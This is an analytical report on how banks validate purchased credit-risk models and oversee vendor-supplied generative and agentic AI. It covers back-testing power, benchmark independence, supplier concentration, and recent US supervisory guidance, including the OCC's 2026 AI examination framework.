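Suppose an applicant's debts rise from 20 to 30 percent of income and the model's probability of default (PD) rises from 2.0 to 3.9 percent. The log-odds of default have then risen from −3.9 to −3.2. If they rise in a straight line with debt, another ten points of debt should bring them to −2.5, a PD of 7.6 percent. If the model returns 20 percent instead, the formula has a jump or a bend in that range, and the validator can ask the vendor to explain it.

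This kind of test is good at finding inputs that push the PD the wrong way, inputs the model ignores, and blank fields it treats as zeros. It is much less likely to find a fault that appears only in rare conditions. With 12 inputs and five possible levels for each, there are about 244 million possible combinations. If a fault affects one in 10,000 of them, a validator who tries 1,000 at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. Choosing cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as applicants with no income, no credit history or a very large loan, works better than random testing.

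This test cannot show whether the vendor's training data represents the bank's borrowers. A validator might recover every coefficient exactly and still not know that the vendor fitted the model to salaried city-dwellers, while the bank lends to farmers with seasonal incomes. The model would respond sensibly to each change in its inputs but give the wrong probability of default for these farmers.

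The same method does catch many unannounced updates. The validator runs the same 500 invented applicants through the model every week. Unlike many AI models that banks buy, a PD model should give the same applicant the same answer each time, so any change means somebody has altered the model or its settings. An update that affects 2 percent of applicants would almost certainly show up. An update that affects one applicant in 1,000 would have about a 39 percent chance of showing up.

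The OCC recommended testing the original and adjusted versions of a model against the same later outcomes to see whether the change improved it. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. But a bank can run this test on a vendor's model only if the vendor keeps the old version running.

### Building a simpler rival

A validator can also fit a simple model to the bank's own loans and run it alongside the vendor's on the same applicants. A lender with 60 defaults a year has too little data to fit a model with a dozen variables, but one with three or four might still be a useful comparison.

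Comparing the vendor model's probabilities of default (PDs) with a rival model's on real applicants is particularly good at catching mistakes in how the bank uses the product. Suppose the bank's system sends monthly income to a vendor model that expects annual income. A validator who tests the model by typing in invented applicants with annual incomes will see nothing wrong. But on real applicants, the vendor's PDs will be far higher than the rival's, and the validator will want to know why.

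Comparing the vendor's model with a rival model can show where to look more closely. Suppose the two agree on average, but for customers with less than two years of credit history the vendor's model predicts that 1 percent will default within a year and the rival predicts 3 percent. The validator checks the records and finds that 12 of 400 such customers defaulted in a year, where the vendor's model predicted four. If the true rate were 1 percent and defaults were independent, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing 12 or more. The evidence is somewhat weaker if the validator searched many groups for the biggest gap, but it would still be hard to dismiss.

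Comparing the vendor's model with a second one also reveals little about rare conditions. A simple model fitted to a few dozen defaults would be no more reliable than the vendor's if the local property market collapsed, and probably less reliable, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the vendor's model would work then. The comparison is better at detecting unrepresentative training data, because the bank fits the second model to its own borrowers. That advantage disappears if the bank instead buys the second model from a firm that uses the same credit bureau's data as the vendor. A sudden widening of the gap between the two models' predictions can also reveal that the vendor has updated its model, provided that neither the second model nor the bank's mix of applicants has changed.

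A bank that buys a model may lack the staff to build a rival, but a consultant can build one. RiskSpan points out that the rival can also serve as a back-up if the vendor disappears. For a small bank with a handful of standard models, though, the expense may be hard to justify, and American supervisors no longer expect a rival model.

### Waiting for defaults

Of these tests, only outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened to the bank's own customers. Most banks have too few defaults for that comparison to be reliable.

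Suppose a vendor claims a PD of 1 percent for a bank's borrowers, but the true figure is 1.5 percent. The bank has 1,000 loans, and borrowers default independently. The vendor's figure implies an average of 10 defaults a year. As in the earlier example of a yearly validation, a validator who accepts a 5 percent chance of rejecting an accurate model rejects it at 16 or more defaults. (The test is one-sided because the concern is that the PD is too low.) At the true PD, the bank expects 15 defaults, and 16 or more occur only about 43 percent of the time. The model therefore passes more often than not, even though the true PD is 50 percent higher than the vendor claims.

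More loans help considerably:

| Loans | Expected defaults if the PD is 1% | Reject at | Chance of detecting a true PD of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 29 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 118 | over 99% |

A bank with 1,000 loans could combine five years of results and test the model as well as a bank with 5,000 loans could in one year, provided the vendor didn't change the model during that time. If the model was wrong, the bank would by then have mispriced its loans for five years.

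But these percentages assume that borrowers default independently. Suppose instead that one year in five is bad for the economy, and that the vendor's 1 percent is an average of 2 percent in bad years and 0.75 percent in normal ones. With 1,000 loans, a validator who still rejects the model at 16 defaults would reject an accurate model about 17 percent of the time, nearly always because the year was bad. To bring that below 5 percent, the validator has to raise the threshold to 24 defaults.

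If the true PDs are 50 percent higher in both kinds of year, averaging 1.5 percent, the count reaches 24 only about 18 percent of the time. With 10,000 loans, this rises to only 20 percent. More loans average out the luck of individual borrowers, but a single year still reflects only one state of the economy, so the validator can't tell whether a high default count comes from a bad model or a bad year.

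The validator can resolve this by working out what kind of year it was. If the validator knows the year was normal, it should compare the defaults on 10,000 loans with the 75 expected. With the faulty model there will be about 112, and the test will detect the fault about 98 percent of the time. But the bank can make that comparison only if it knows what PD the model would give in a normal year and in a recession. Only the vendor can say whether the 1 percent is an average over good and bad years or a forecast for this one. This is probably among the most valuable questions a bank can ask, because the vendor could answer it without disclosing any code.

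In the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC (2024) later adopted, the agencies accepted that statistical tests often can't clearly reject a false hypothesis or confirm a true one. They recommended using several tests because each has its own weaknesses. A passed back-test is therefore weak evidence for long-horizon models with few defaults. Few readers would be reassured by "no problem found" if they knew the test misses this error 57 percent of the time, so a validation report should state how large an error the test could have detected.

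Outcomes analysis can expose unrepresentative training data, but usually only if the validator tests groups of customers separately. Suppose the vendor's model assigns every customer a PD of 1 percent. Of the bank's 1,000 customers, 900 are salaried and default at a rate of 0.8 percent, while 100 are self-employed and default at 2.8 percent. The overall default rate is 1 percent, so the model passes a test on all customers together. A separate test of the self-employed that rejects the model at four or more defaults would catch the error only about 31 percent of the time. The error becomes expensive if the bank starts lending more to the self-employed. Once they are half of its customers, the true average PD is 1.8 percent, but the model still predicts 1 percent.

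Some faults never appear in the bank's results. If the model gives good applicants a high probability of default (PD), the bank turns them away and never learns that they would have repaid. The results also can't show how the model would perform in conditions that haven't occurred. Unannounced updates make the results harder to interpret, because defaults arrive up to a year after the estimate. If the vendor changed the model in June, the year's results mix two versions, and the new version's good performance can hide the old one's poor performance. The bank can separate them if the vendor supplies a version number and the bank records it, along with the date, for every PD.

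### The case for secrecy

Vendors mainly argue that their models are proprietary. A firm may spend years collecting loan records and testing formulas, and a competitor who saw the result could copy it quickly. The logistic example above suggests that the fear of copying is reasonable, since even a customer with no access to the code might recover a simple formula. If vendors couldn't protect their work, fewer would build models, and small banks would have fewer good ones to buy.

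Vendors could give other reasons for limiting access to their models. A criminal who knows which payments trigger an alert can avoid making them, so the case for secrecy is strongest for models that detect fraud or money laundering. Lenders may have shared their records with the vendor on condition that nobody else sees them. A vendor with 500 clients also can't give each client's validator a week with its developers.

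These reasons justify withholding code, exact weights and individual loan records, but not a list of known limitations, the years and types of borrower in the training data, back-test results, or notice of an update. A competitor could learn little of value from the items in that second group. Yet assumptions and limitations were the subject on which most of RMA's respondents found vendors' documents lacking. Some vendors may claim secrecy because they have not done the tests and would rather not admit it.

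Market power probably explains part of the rest. In ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models*, a risk officer says there is normally a middle ground, but that vendors with most of a market "may just say no".

### What contracts, reviewers and other banks can add

A bank has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. ProSight's *Mind the Model Gaps* describes clauses that its validation consortium drafted for banks to propose. The clauses would entitle the bank to enough information to judge whether the model suits it, and commit the vendor to professional standards. The bank would also inherit any guarantees from the vendor's subcontractors and have a say over work done offshore.

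ProSight's 2025 survey found that banks with stronger contract language were nearly three times as likely to get useful disclosures. The wording may not be the reason, because large banks can insist on better contracts and vendors may also answer their questions more readily regardless of the contract. Small banks depend more on vendors and would benefit most from these clauses, but they are the least able to get them because a dominant vendor typically offers them a standard contract.

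They also require the bank to know that it is buying a model. RiskSpan has often seen banks buy what they took for a simple application and later learn from a regulator or their own risk staff that they had to validate it. By then the vendor has been paid and has less reason to answer questions. Asking early sometimes works. One risk manager told ProSight that his team had found a serious flaw in an outsourced loan-origination model, whose makers did not understand bank regulation, and that the bank had declined to use it.

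A clause that made the vendor pay for a bad PD model would be stronger, but hard to write. If the vendor had to pay whenever defaults exceeded a threshold, it would owe money in every recession, even if the model was sound. If the bank had to prove a fault first, it would face the statistical problem described above.

In an escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits its code with a third party, who releases it to the bank if the vendor fails or stops supporting the product. This would help a bank plan for a vendor's exit, as regulators asked in their 2011 guidance, but the code normally stays sealed while the vendor is in business, so the validator learns nothing from it. The bank also can't be sure that the deposited code is complete or current. To check, it could ask the escrow agent to run the code on the file of 500 invented applicants and compare the results with the live model's. A bank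 that receives the code without the training data or anyone who understands the model may be able to run it but not update it.

A vendor can let one outside reviewer read the code that the bank can't see, under a confidentiality agreement, and give every client the same report. This is far cheaper than giving each client's validator access. Fryzel, a partner at the law firm Chapman and Cutler, advised banks to require in the contract that the vendor validate the model or supply an independent validation report. (He took the 2011 guidance to require validation every year, a reading the OCC later rejected for community banks.)

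When a vendor commissions an outside review of its model, it chooses and pays the reviewer. Suppose a competent reviewer catches a certain serious flaw 70 percent of the time. If the vendor hired three such reviewers and their errors were independent, there would be about a 66 percent chance that at least one report missed the flaw, and the vendor could show clients only that report. A bank should therefore ask how many reviews the vendor commissioned, who set the scope, and whether it can read the whole report, including unresolved findings. Even an honest report covers the vendor's product in general. The reviewer won't know that a particular bank sends the model the wrong income figure or lends to seasonal workers, so the bank still has to validate its own use.

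Several banks could instead hire a validation team together. A vendor that refuses one small client might cooperate with 20 of them, and the banks would choose the reviewer and share the cost. SR 26-2, the current American guidance, allows outside parties to validate vendor products. The banks could also pool their results. Ten banks with 1,000 loans each would together have 10,000, enough to detect the PD of 1.5 percent almost every time if defaults were independent. If all ten lend in the same economy, pooling a single year's results helps much less, as the earlier example showed.

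Comparing the banks with one another would help more, because it would identify outliers, as it can in the Federal Reserve's stress tests. If the vendor's PDs are too low at only one bank, that bank's validator can look for unusual customers or a setup mistake without seeing the vendor's code. The banks would have to agree on a definition of default and share loan performance data with each other, or at least with the joint team. They would also all depend on the same team to notice a fault.

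## When many banks and their validators rely on the same supplier

Banks that license the same vendor's model share any fault in it. If they also hire the same team to validate it, a fault the team misses can remain at all of them. The same problem can arise within a single bank, when several of its models use the same purchased forecast or when a validator compares a model with a benchmark built from the same data. In all these cases, estimates and checks that look separate can be wrong for the same reason.

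| What is shared | Example | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| One model among many banks | Forty lenders license the same probability of default (PD) model | The vendor or a supervisor |
| Data or assumptions among one bank's models | The loss allowance, stress test and capital plan all use one unemployment forecast | The bank |
| Data between a model and its benchmark | Both PD models come from the same credit bureau's records | The validator, if the vendors disclose their sources |

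### One forecast behind several models

Validators usually examine one model at a time, but supervisors have long asked banks to consider the combined risk of their models too. *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco to banks in its district, told them to manage model risk both individually and in the aggregate. The Federal Reserve now says that aggregate risk reflects dependencies among models, "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies", and anything else that could affect several models at once.

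A commentary on Mondaq, which carries articles by law firms and other advisers, applies this to the models a bank uses for its loss allowance, stress tests, liquidity and capital planning. These models often share economic scenarios and vendors. The commentator added the point about vendors, but it follows naturally from the Federal Reserve's concern with common data.

Suppose a bank has ten lending models, each covering $200 million of loans. The bank classes each model as immaterial, as SR 26-2 allows, and does little more than monitor it. All ten use one vendor's forecast of house prices. If the forecast is too optimistic and each model understates losses by 1 percent of the loans it covers, the error is $2 million per model but $20 million across the bank. Validators who review each model separately could dismiss the error as small.

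To find it, the bank has to record every model's outside suppliers and main assumptions in its inventory, change the shared forecast in all ten models at once, and add up the results. The Federal Reserve says an effective inventory helps manage risk in aggregate, but it does not say that the inventory should list suppliers. Listing only direct suppliers may not be enough, since two competing vendors can buy their data from the same credit bureau.

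### When the benchmark shares the model's data

The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 warning about false comfort applies most strongly to this kind of benchmark. SR 26-2 leaves out the warning and mentions benchmarking only once, as a test that may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. The models whose theory a validator can't evaluate are often vendor models, so the warning would have been most useful there.

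Its importance depends on how often a flawed model would match the benchmark. Suppose that 80 of every 100 models are sound, and that a sound model matches its benchmark 90 percent of the time. A flawed model matches an independent benchmark 20 percent of the time, but it matches a benchmark built on the same data 80 percent of the time. (These rates are hypothetical.)

| Out of 100 models | Independent benchmark | Benchmark with the same data |
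|---|---|---|
| Sound models that match | 72 | 72 |
| Flawed models that match | 4 | 16 |
| Chance that a matching model is sound | 95% | 82% |
| Chance that a model that doesn't match is sound | 33% | 67% |

Before the test, the validator was 80 percent confident in the model. A match with the independent benchmark raises that confidence to about 95 percent, while a match with the other benchmark raises it only to about 82 percent. More models also match in the weaker test, 88 instead of 76.

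The overall figure of 82 percent does not distinguish between types of fault. Suppose that 15 of the 20 flawed models have bad data, which the benchmark always reproduces. The other five have faults such as coding errors, and one of those five matches by chance. Only one of the 88 matching models then has a fault of this second type, so a match lowers the chance of such a fault from 5 percent to about 1 percent. But 15 of the 88 have bad data, so a match slightly raises the chance of bad data, from 15 percent to 17 percent. A validation report should therefore state which faults the benchmark could have exposed.

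A crude independent benchmark can be more useful than a sophisticated one that shares the model's data. If the crude benchmark matches 70 percent of sound models and 20 percent of flawed ones, a match raises confidence that a model is sound to 93 percent. However, the validator has to investigate 24 sound models that fail to match, instead of eight with the sophisticated benchmark.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

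The best recent figures on shared suppliers concern AI and cover much more than PD models. The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the markets for specialized hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models as highly concentrated. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, thought widespread use of common models and data could make banks' trading, lending and pricing move together and so amplify stress in markets.

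A year later, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cited surveys by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Outside firms implemented 33 percent of AI uses in British financial services in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most common model providers accounted for 44 percent of the providers that firms named, up from 18 percent. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use.

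These figures show that reliance on a few suppliers is growing, but not how much damage a supplier's mistake would do. A provider's share of the names in a survey doesn't measure its share of lending decisions. The firms also considered only about 16 percent of the uses implemented by outsiders to be highly material.

Concentration figures are probably more informative about outages than about wrong estimates. Clients notice almost immediately when a cloud provider stops working, but they may not notice that a vendor's PDs are a third too low until borrowers default. Comparing figures with another client of the same vendor would not reveal the error, because the two banks' figures would agree.

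No bank can see how many others use its vendor's model. The Board suggests that authorities count the institutions that use each common pre-trained model, its features or its training data. With a similar count for credit models, supervisors would know which vendor's mistake would affect the most lenders.

### When every lender uses the same model

A shared model could fail everywhere when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing can also lead to worse decisions in normal times, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. In their main model, two firms choose candidates in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one available to both.

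An invented lending example shows why the result is possible. Two banks can each make one more business loan. Three businesses apply, and only one is a good risk. A bank's own judgment ranks the good business first 60 percent of the time, and a vendor's model does so 70 percent of the time. When either one fails to rank it first, the good business is equally likely to come second or third. The banks' own judgments are independent, but if both use the vendor's model they get the same ranking. The bank that chooses second takes the highest-ranked business left on its list.

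| Chance that a bank gets the good borrower | Rival uses the vendor's model | Rival uses its own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses the vendor's model | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Bank uses its own judgment | 40.5% | 44.0% |

Each bank does better with the vendor's model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 42.5 percent chance of choosing the good business. If both had relied on their own judgment, that chance would have been 44 percent. When the shared ranking puts a bad business on top, the bank choosing second gets only that ranking's second choice, whereas a separate ranking would give it another chance to identify the good business.

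The harm arises only when the model is slightly better than the banks' judgment. In this example, both banks adopt the model and end up worse off only if its accuracy is between about 67 and 76 percent. At 80 percent, each bank would have a 45 percent chance and sharing would help. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a harmful level of accuracy exists under two fairly mild conditions on the rankings, but they did not test the idea on banks.

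Their result also depends on firms competing for a limited number of good candidates, whereas a consumer lender can usually lend to everyone it approves. Suppose three lenders assess the same applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three reject a good applicant only 0.1 percent of the time, but a bad applicant who tries all three has a 27 percent chance of getting a loan from at least one. If they share a model, both figures are 10 percent. Sharing a model therefore shuts more good borrowers out of the market, but it also means fewer bad borrowers can find credit by shopping around. However, a bad borrower whom the shared model accepts can borrow from all three lenders, so all three can lose money on the same person.

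Some evidence suggests that people do get the same decision everywhere. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites work by Bommasani and colleagues that documented this among separately deployed models. In the study's own market, where prices and capacities respond to AI systems' choices, those choices were extremely similar at first, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions. Something similar might happen in lending. If every bank pursues the same borrowers, the interest rates those borrowers pay will fall, and a lender can then earn more by looking for good borrowers among those the shared model rejects.

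Evidence of wider financial harm is limited. The Financial Stability Board wrote in 2025 that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. However, few of the 19 jurisdictions whose authorities it surveyed collected data on such correlations, and it noted that direct measures were not available. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think the harm doesn't exist. The Board also cited a working paper that linked outages of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to changes in trading volume and price volatility. This suggests some investors depend on one supplier, but it does not show that they share its errors.

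Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when the economy changed. This reasonably describes what happened before the 2008 crisis, but lenders with quite different models would also have lost money when house prices fell. To separate the effect of similar models from that of falling house prices, researchers would need to compare one vendor's clients with similar banks that used other models, and to know which version each bank was running. Vendors and supervisors could assemble those records, but outside researchers probably could not.

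### What banks gain by sharing

A vendor with many clients can use far more data than any one of them has. If a bank estimates a PD of 2 percent from 1,000 loans, and borrowers default independently, the 95 percent margin of error from chance alone is about 0.9 percentage points. A vendor with 100,000 similar loans can reduce that to about 0.09 points, but the larger number of loans does not remove errors that come from an unrepresentative sample.

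A vendor can pool models as well as data. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares employers who each rely on their own estimates with employers who share a model that averages those estimates. An employer hiring separately uses only a small part of the group's combined information in each decision, while the shared model uses all of it every time. By the same reasoning, a vendor that combined several different PD models would give each client some protection against one model's mistakes. A vendor that fits a single formula to pooled records provides the extra data but not the variety of methods.

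The same paper disputes an earlier theoretical result that sharing an algorithm could be arbitrarily worse for society than using many different ones. It argues that if firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology, having that choice can do only modest harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk in the hiring market it models, but leaves open how bad the effect could be in other models. These results are reassuring about the average quality of decisions, but less relevant to a supervisor who worries about many banks failing in the same year, because a bank failure does more damage when other banks are also in trouble.

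A widely used model may also be better tested. If 50 banks each have a 5 percent chance of noticing a fault in a given year, and they check independently, the chance that at least one will notice is 92 percent. If 48 of them don't check because they assume another bank has, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Even when one bank finds the fault, the others benefit only if the vendor fixes it or tells them. A bank should therefore ask the vendor what its other clients tested and what it did about their complaints.

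The Financial Stability Board adds that large providers can improve banks' resilience, and that having too many providers can make a bank's systems hard to manage. Sharing a model therefore seems reasonable for a small lender with little data of its own. But if the lender also gets its benchmark and validation report from the same vendor, nobody involved is likely to catch the vendor's mistakes.

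### The agencies' September 2026 proposal

On 11 September 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, proposed new guidance on banks' relationships with outside firms. It would replace the three bank regulators' 2023 guidance, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. The agencies later extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance to December 16* (2026). They plan to rescind the 2023 guidance only when they adopt a final version, which will not be binding.

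The proposal would let banks rely more on shared checks. A legal summary on Mondaq lists consortia, certification organizations, and assessments by consultants, auditors or law firms. Credible summaries of proprietary information could also be enough in some circumstances. A certificate would not give a bank a safe harbor. The agencies accept that a bank may be unable to get every document or contract term it wants, and they say no contract terms are generally expected, even for higher-risk suppliers.

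A shared assessment of a vendor's model would reduce the average number of banks that miss a serious fault, but make it more likely that they all miss it. Suppose 20 banks each check the model themselves, and each has a 60 percent chance of finding the fault. On average, eight of them will miss it. If they all rely on one expert assessor with a 90 percent chance of finding it, the average falls to two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 will miss it. If the banks checked separately and their errors were independent, that chance would be almost zero. In practice, the same faults tend to be hard for everyone to find, so the difference would be smaller. The banks could keep much of the benefit of both arrangements if a few of them still ran their own tests and shared the results.

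Lawyers disagree about the direction of the proposal. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* calls it a deregulatory rewrite that gives banks more room to argue that a supplier needs little oversight. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose More Prescriptive Third-Party Risk Management Framework* points to the specific elements that banks would have to address in board-approved policies. The text gives some support to both readings, because the agencies describe a bank's program in detail but also promise to defer to its reasonable judgment. The second article also discusses an FDIC idea for an industry body that would set common standards for suppliers and certify them. That could spare thousands of banks from asking the same vendor the same questions, but it would make them all dependent on one certifier.

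### Pressure on the largest suppliers

The three bank regulators also issued a joint statement on core service providers, the firms whose systems process transactions, maintain accounts and run online banking for smaller banks. They did not ask for comments on it, so the December deadline does not affect its status. The statement refers to an earlier request for information, in which the OCC (2025) asked how difficulties with these and other essential suppliers affected community banks' ability to compete.

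The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight* describes a statement in which the agencies say that a few large providers have a substantial share of the market, so small banks have little bargaining power and struggle to get information. When the agencies decide how closely to supervise a provider, they will consider its transparency, contracts and technology. They may also act directly against a provider that contributes to unsafe practices or violations.

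This approach suits the problem better than asking each bank to negotiate harder, because a provider cannot easily refuse a regulator with enforcement powers. But the statement covers core providers, so a firm that only sells PD models is probably outside its scope.

The statement could still help validators indirectly. The agencies list contract terms that restrict a bank's ability to compare providers or connect other firms' products to the core system. These terms could prevent a bank from running an independent benchmark on its live loan applications. If supervisors persuade core providers to relax them, a small bank will find it easier to test one supplier's model against another's.

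## How banks and supervisors check generative and agentic AI

Banks have begun to use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can also act through other software, for example by releasing a payment. Many of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As National Law Review notes, many banks get these systems from outside providers, so the difficulties with vendor models and shared suppliers apply here too. Validators developed their usual methods for models that produce a number, and American and Indian supervisors have drawn different conclusions about how far those methods apply to generative and agentic AI.

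### What changes when a model writes or acts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, whereas a probability of default (PD) model gives the same applicant the same PD every time. Suppose a bank's assistant misstates the overdraft fee 5 percent of the time. (This figure and the others below without a named source are invented.) A validator who asks about the fee once will probably get the right answer and miss the problem. Asking 20 times gives a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error, and asking 59 times gives a 95 percent chance. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, so the validator has to rephrase the question as well as repeat it.

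Often there is no single correct answer to compare with. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but a loan file has many acceptable summaries, and people disagree about which ones are good enough. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 percent of a set of summaries and agree on 88 percent of them. If they had passed 90 percent at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

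κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The bank needs clearer marking rules before it can judge how good the summaries are.

The supplier can also alter the model. With a PD model, a validator can run the same invented applicants every week, and any difference in the results shows that the model has changed. A language model will give some different answers even when it hasn't changed, so the validator has to compare error rates. Suppose the assistant normally gets 4 percent of 500 test questions wrong, or about 20. Investigating every week with 28 or more errors would produce two or three false alarms a year. An update that doubles the error rate will almost certainly reach that threshold in the first week, but one that raises it from 4 to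 5 percent has only about a 30 percent chance.

An agent's error can take effect before anyone reviews it. A loan officer can question a strange probability of default before making the loan, but if an agent wrongly releases a hold on a suspicious payment, the money may be gone. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly only about 82 percent of the time. A validator who tests each step separately could pass all ten and miss how often the whole task fails.

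### What validators can still do

Reviewing a model's theory is the part of traditional validation that works least well for language models. A validator can read a logistic regression and ask why debt has a larger coefficient than income, but a language model has no comparable formula. The Federal Reserve already allows for this problem with conventional models and suggests alternatives such as measures of interpretability.

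Much of the rest of model validation still applies. The validator can still check whether the system suits its purpose and whether its inputs are right. For example, an assistant that looks up fees in last year's price list will give wrong answers however good its language model is, and the validator needs only the price list to find the problem.

Outcomes analysis can be easier for generative and agentic AI than for a probability-of-default (PD) model. A bank waits a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, but it can immediately compare a fee the AI quoted with the price list, and it may learn within weeks whether a payment the AI released was fraudulent. Advice, summaries and explanations are harder to check because someone has to grade them.

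Ongoing monitoring matters more, because the system can change after the validator has finished. It also has to cover more than average performance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC wants examiners to consider both that and rare events that could cause material harm. An agent may handle 99.9 percent of payments correctly, but its few errors may all be large.

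### The exclusion in SR 26-2

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on model risk, saying these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates probabilities of default.

Banks remain responsible for the tools that the guidance does not cover. In the same footnote, the agencies said that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for these tools, but they did not say what those controls should be.

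Some of these systems might have fallen outside the guidance anyway, because the agencies define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and an assistant that answers questions about fees doesn't obviously do that. The exclusion matters most when generative AI replaces a conventional model. If a bank replaces its formula for probability of default with a language model that estimates it from the loan file, the bank is still making the same kind of lending decision, but the guidance no longer covers the model behind it.

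### What the OCC told its examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54. The title of *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) uses the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The term does not imply that the systems are cleverer than people. The OCC's framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars. Two of the components appear under two pillars each.

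| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
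| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

The central idea is that controls should depend on consequences, not on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This departs from SR 26-2, which starts with the type of method a bank uses and excludes simple rule-based software altogether. The newer approach seems better for systems that take actions, because losing money to a faulty rule harms a customer as much as losing it to a faulty neural network.

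The OCC also gives examiners four illustrative risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind them: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and the system's provenance. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer messages in Tier 2.

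A system can therefore move up a tier without any change to its code. For example, if a bank lets its underwriting assistant approve loans instead of advising a loan officer, the same language model's mistakes reach customers directly.

The framework creates no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks may do so anyway, since many small banks came to treat a full yearly validation as compulsory under guidance that never required one, and the framework's list of sixteen components would make a convenient checklist. Several law firms that summarized the framework have already advised clients to check whether their controls address its themes.

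### Independence, updates and hidden suppliers

The OCC says that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". This treats independence as a matter of degree, but the OCC does not set a minimum level of it for each tier. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) confirms that the tiers have no fixed controls, and adds that some consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or more substantial audit or independent challenge.

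How much independence is practical depends partly on how often the system changes. Morrison Foerster reports that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of model risk work to a system's consequences, its rate of change, the variability of its outputs and its reliance on outside models. If a supplier updates its system every week, a bank could cite this to argue that there is no time for an independent review, while an examiner could cite it to argue that review is more necessary.

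One way to satisfy both is for independent validators to choose a test's questions, its pass marks and the consequences of failing, and for developers to run the test on every update. This would take little of the validators' time and would stop developers from choosing tests that make their system look good.

Steptoe reports the OCC's view that one-time validation may be insufficient when outputs vary or when new prompts, model updates or a third party's modifications change the system's behavior. Prompts deserve particular attention because they include the bank's own standing instructions to the model. An employee who adds a sentence to those instructions telling the assistant to be more helpful about refunds has changed the system, though probably nobody would think of it as changing a model.

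For purchased systems, the OCC directs examiners' attention to what a supplier's agents can access, whether the bank can see what they do, and whether the supplier must give notice of material changes. A bank may not know all its suppliers. Greenberg Traurig describes software vendors that build their products on another company's AI, which leaves a bank dependent on a firm it has no contract with. If that firm replaces its language model, the bank's vendor may learn of the change on the same day as the bank's customers. A right to advance notice would help, as would a right to keep the old version running for comparison.

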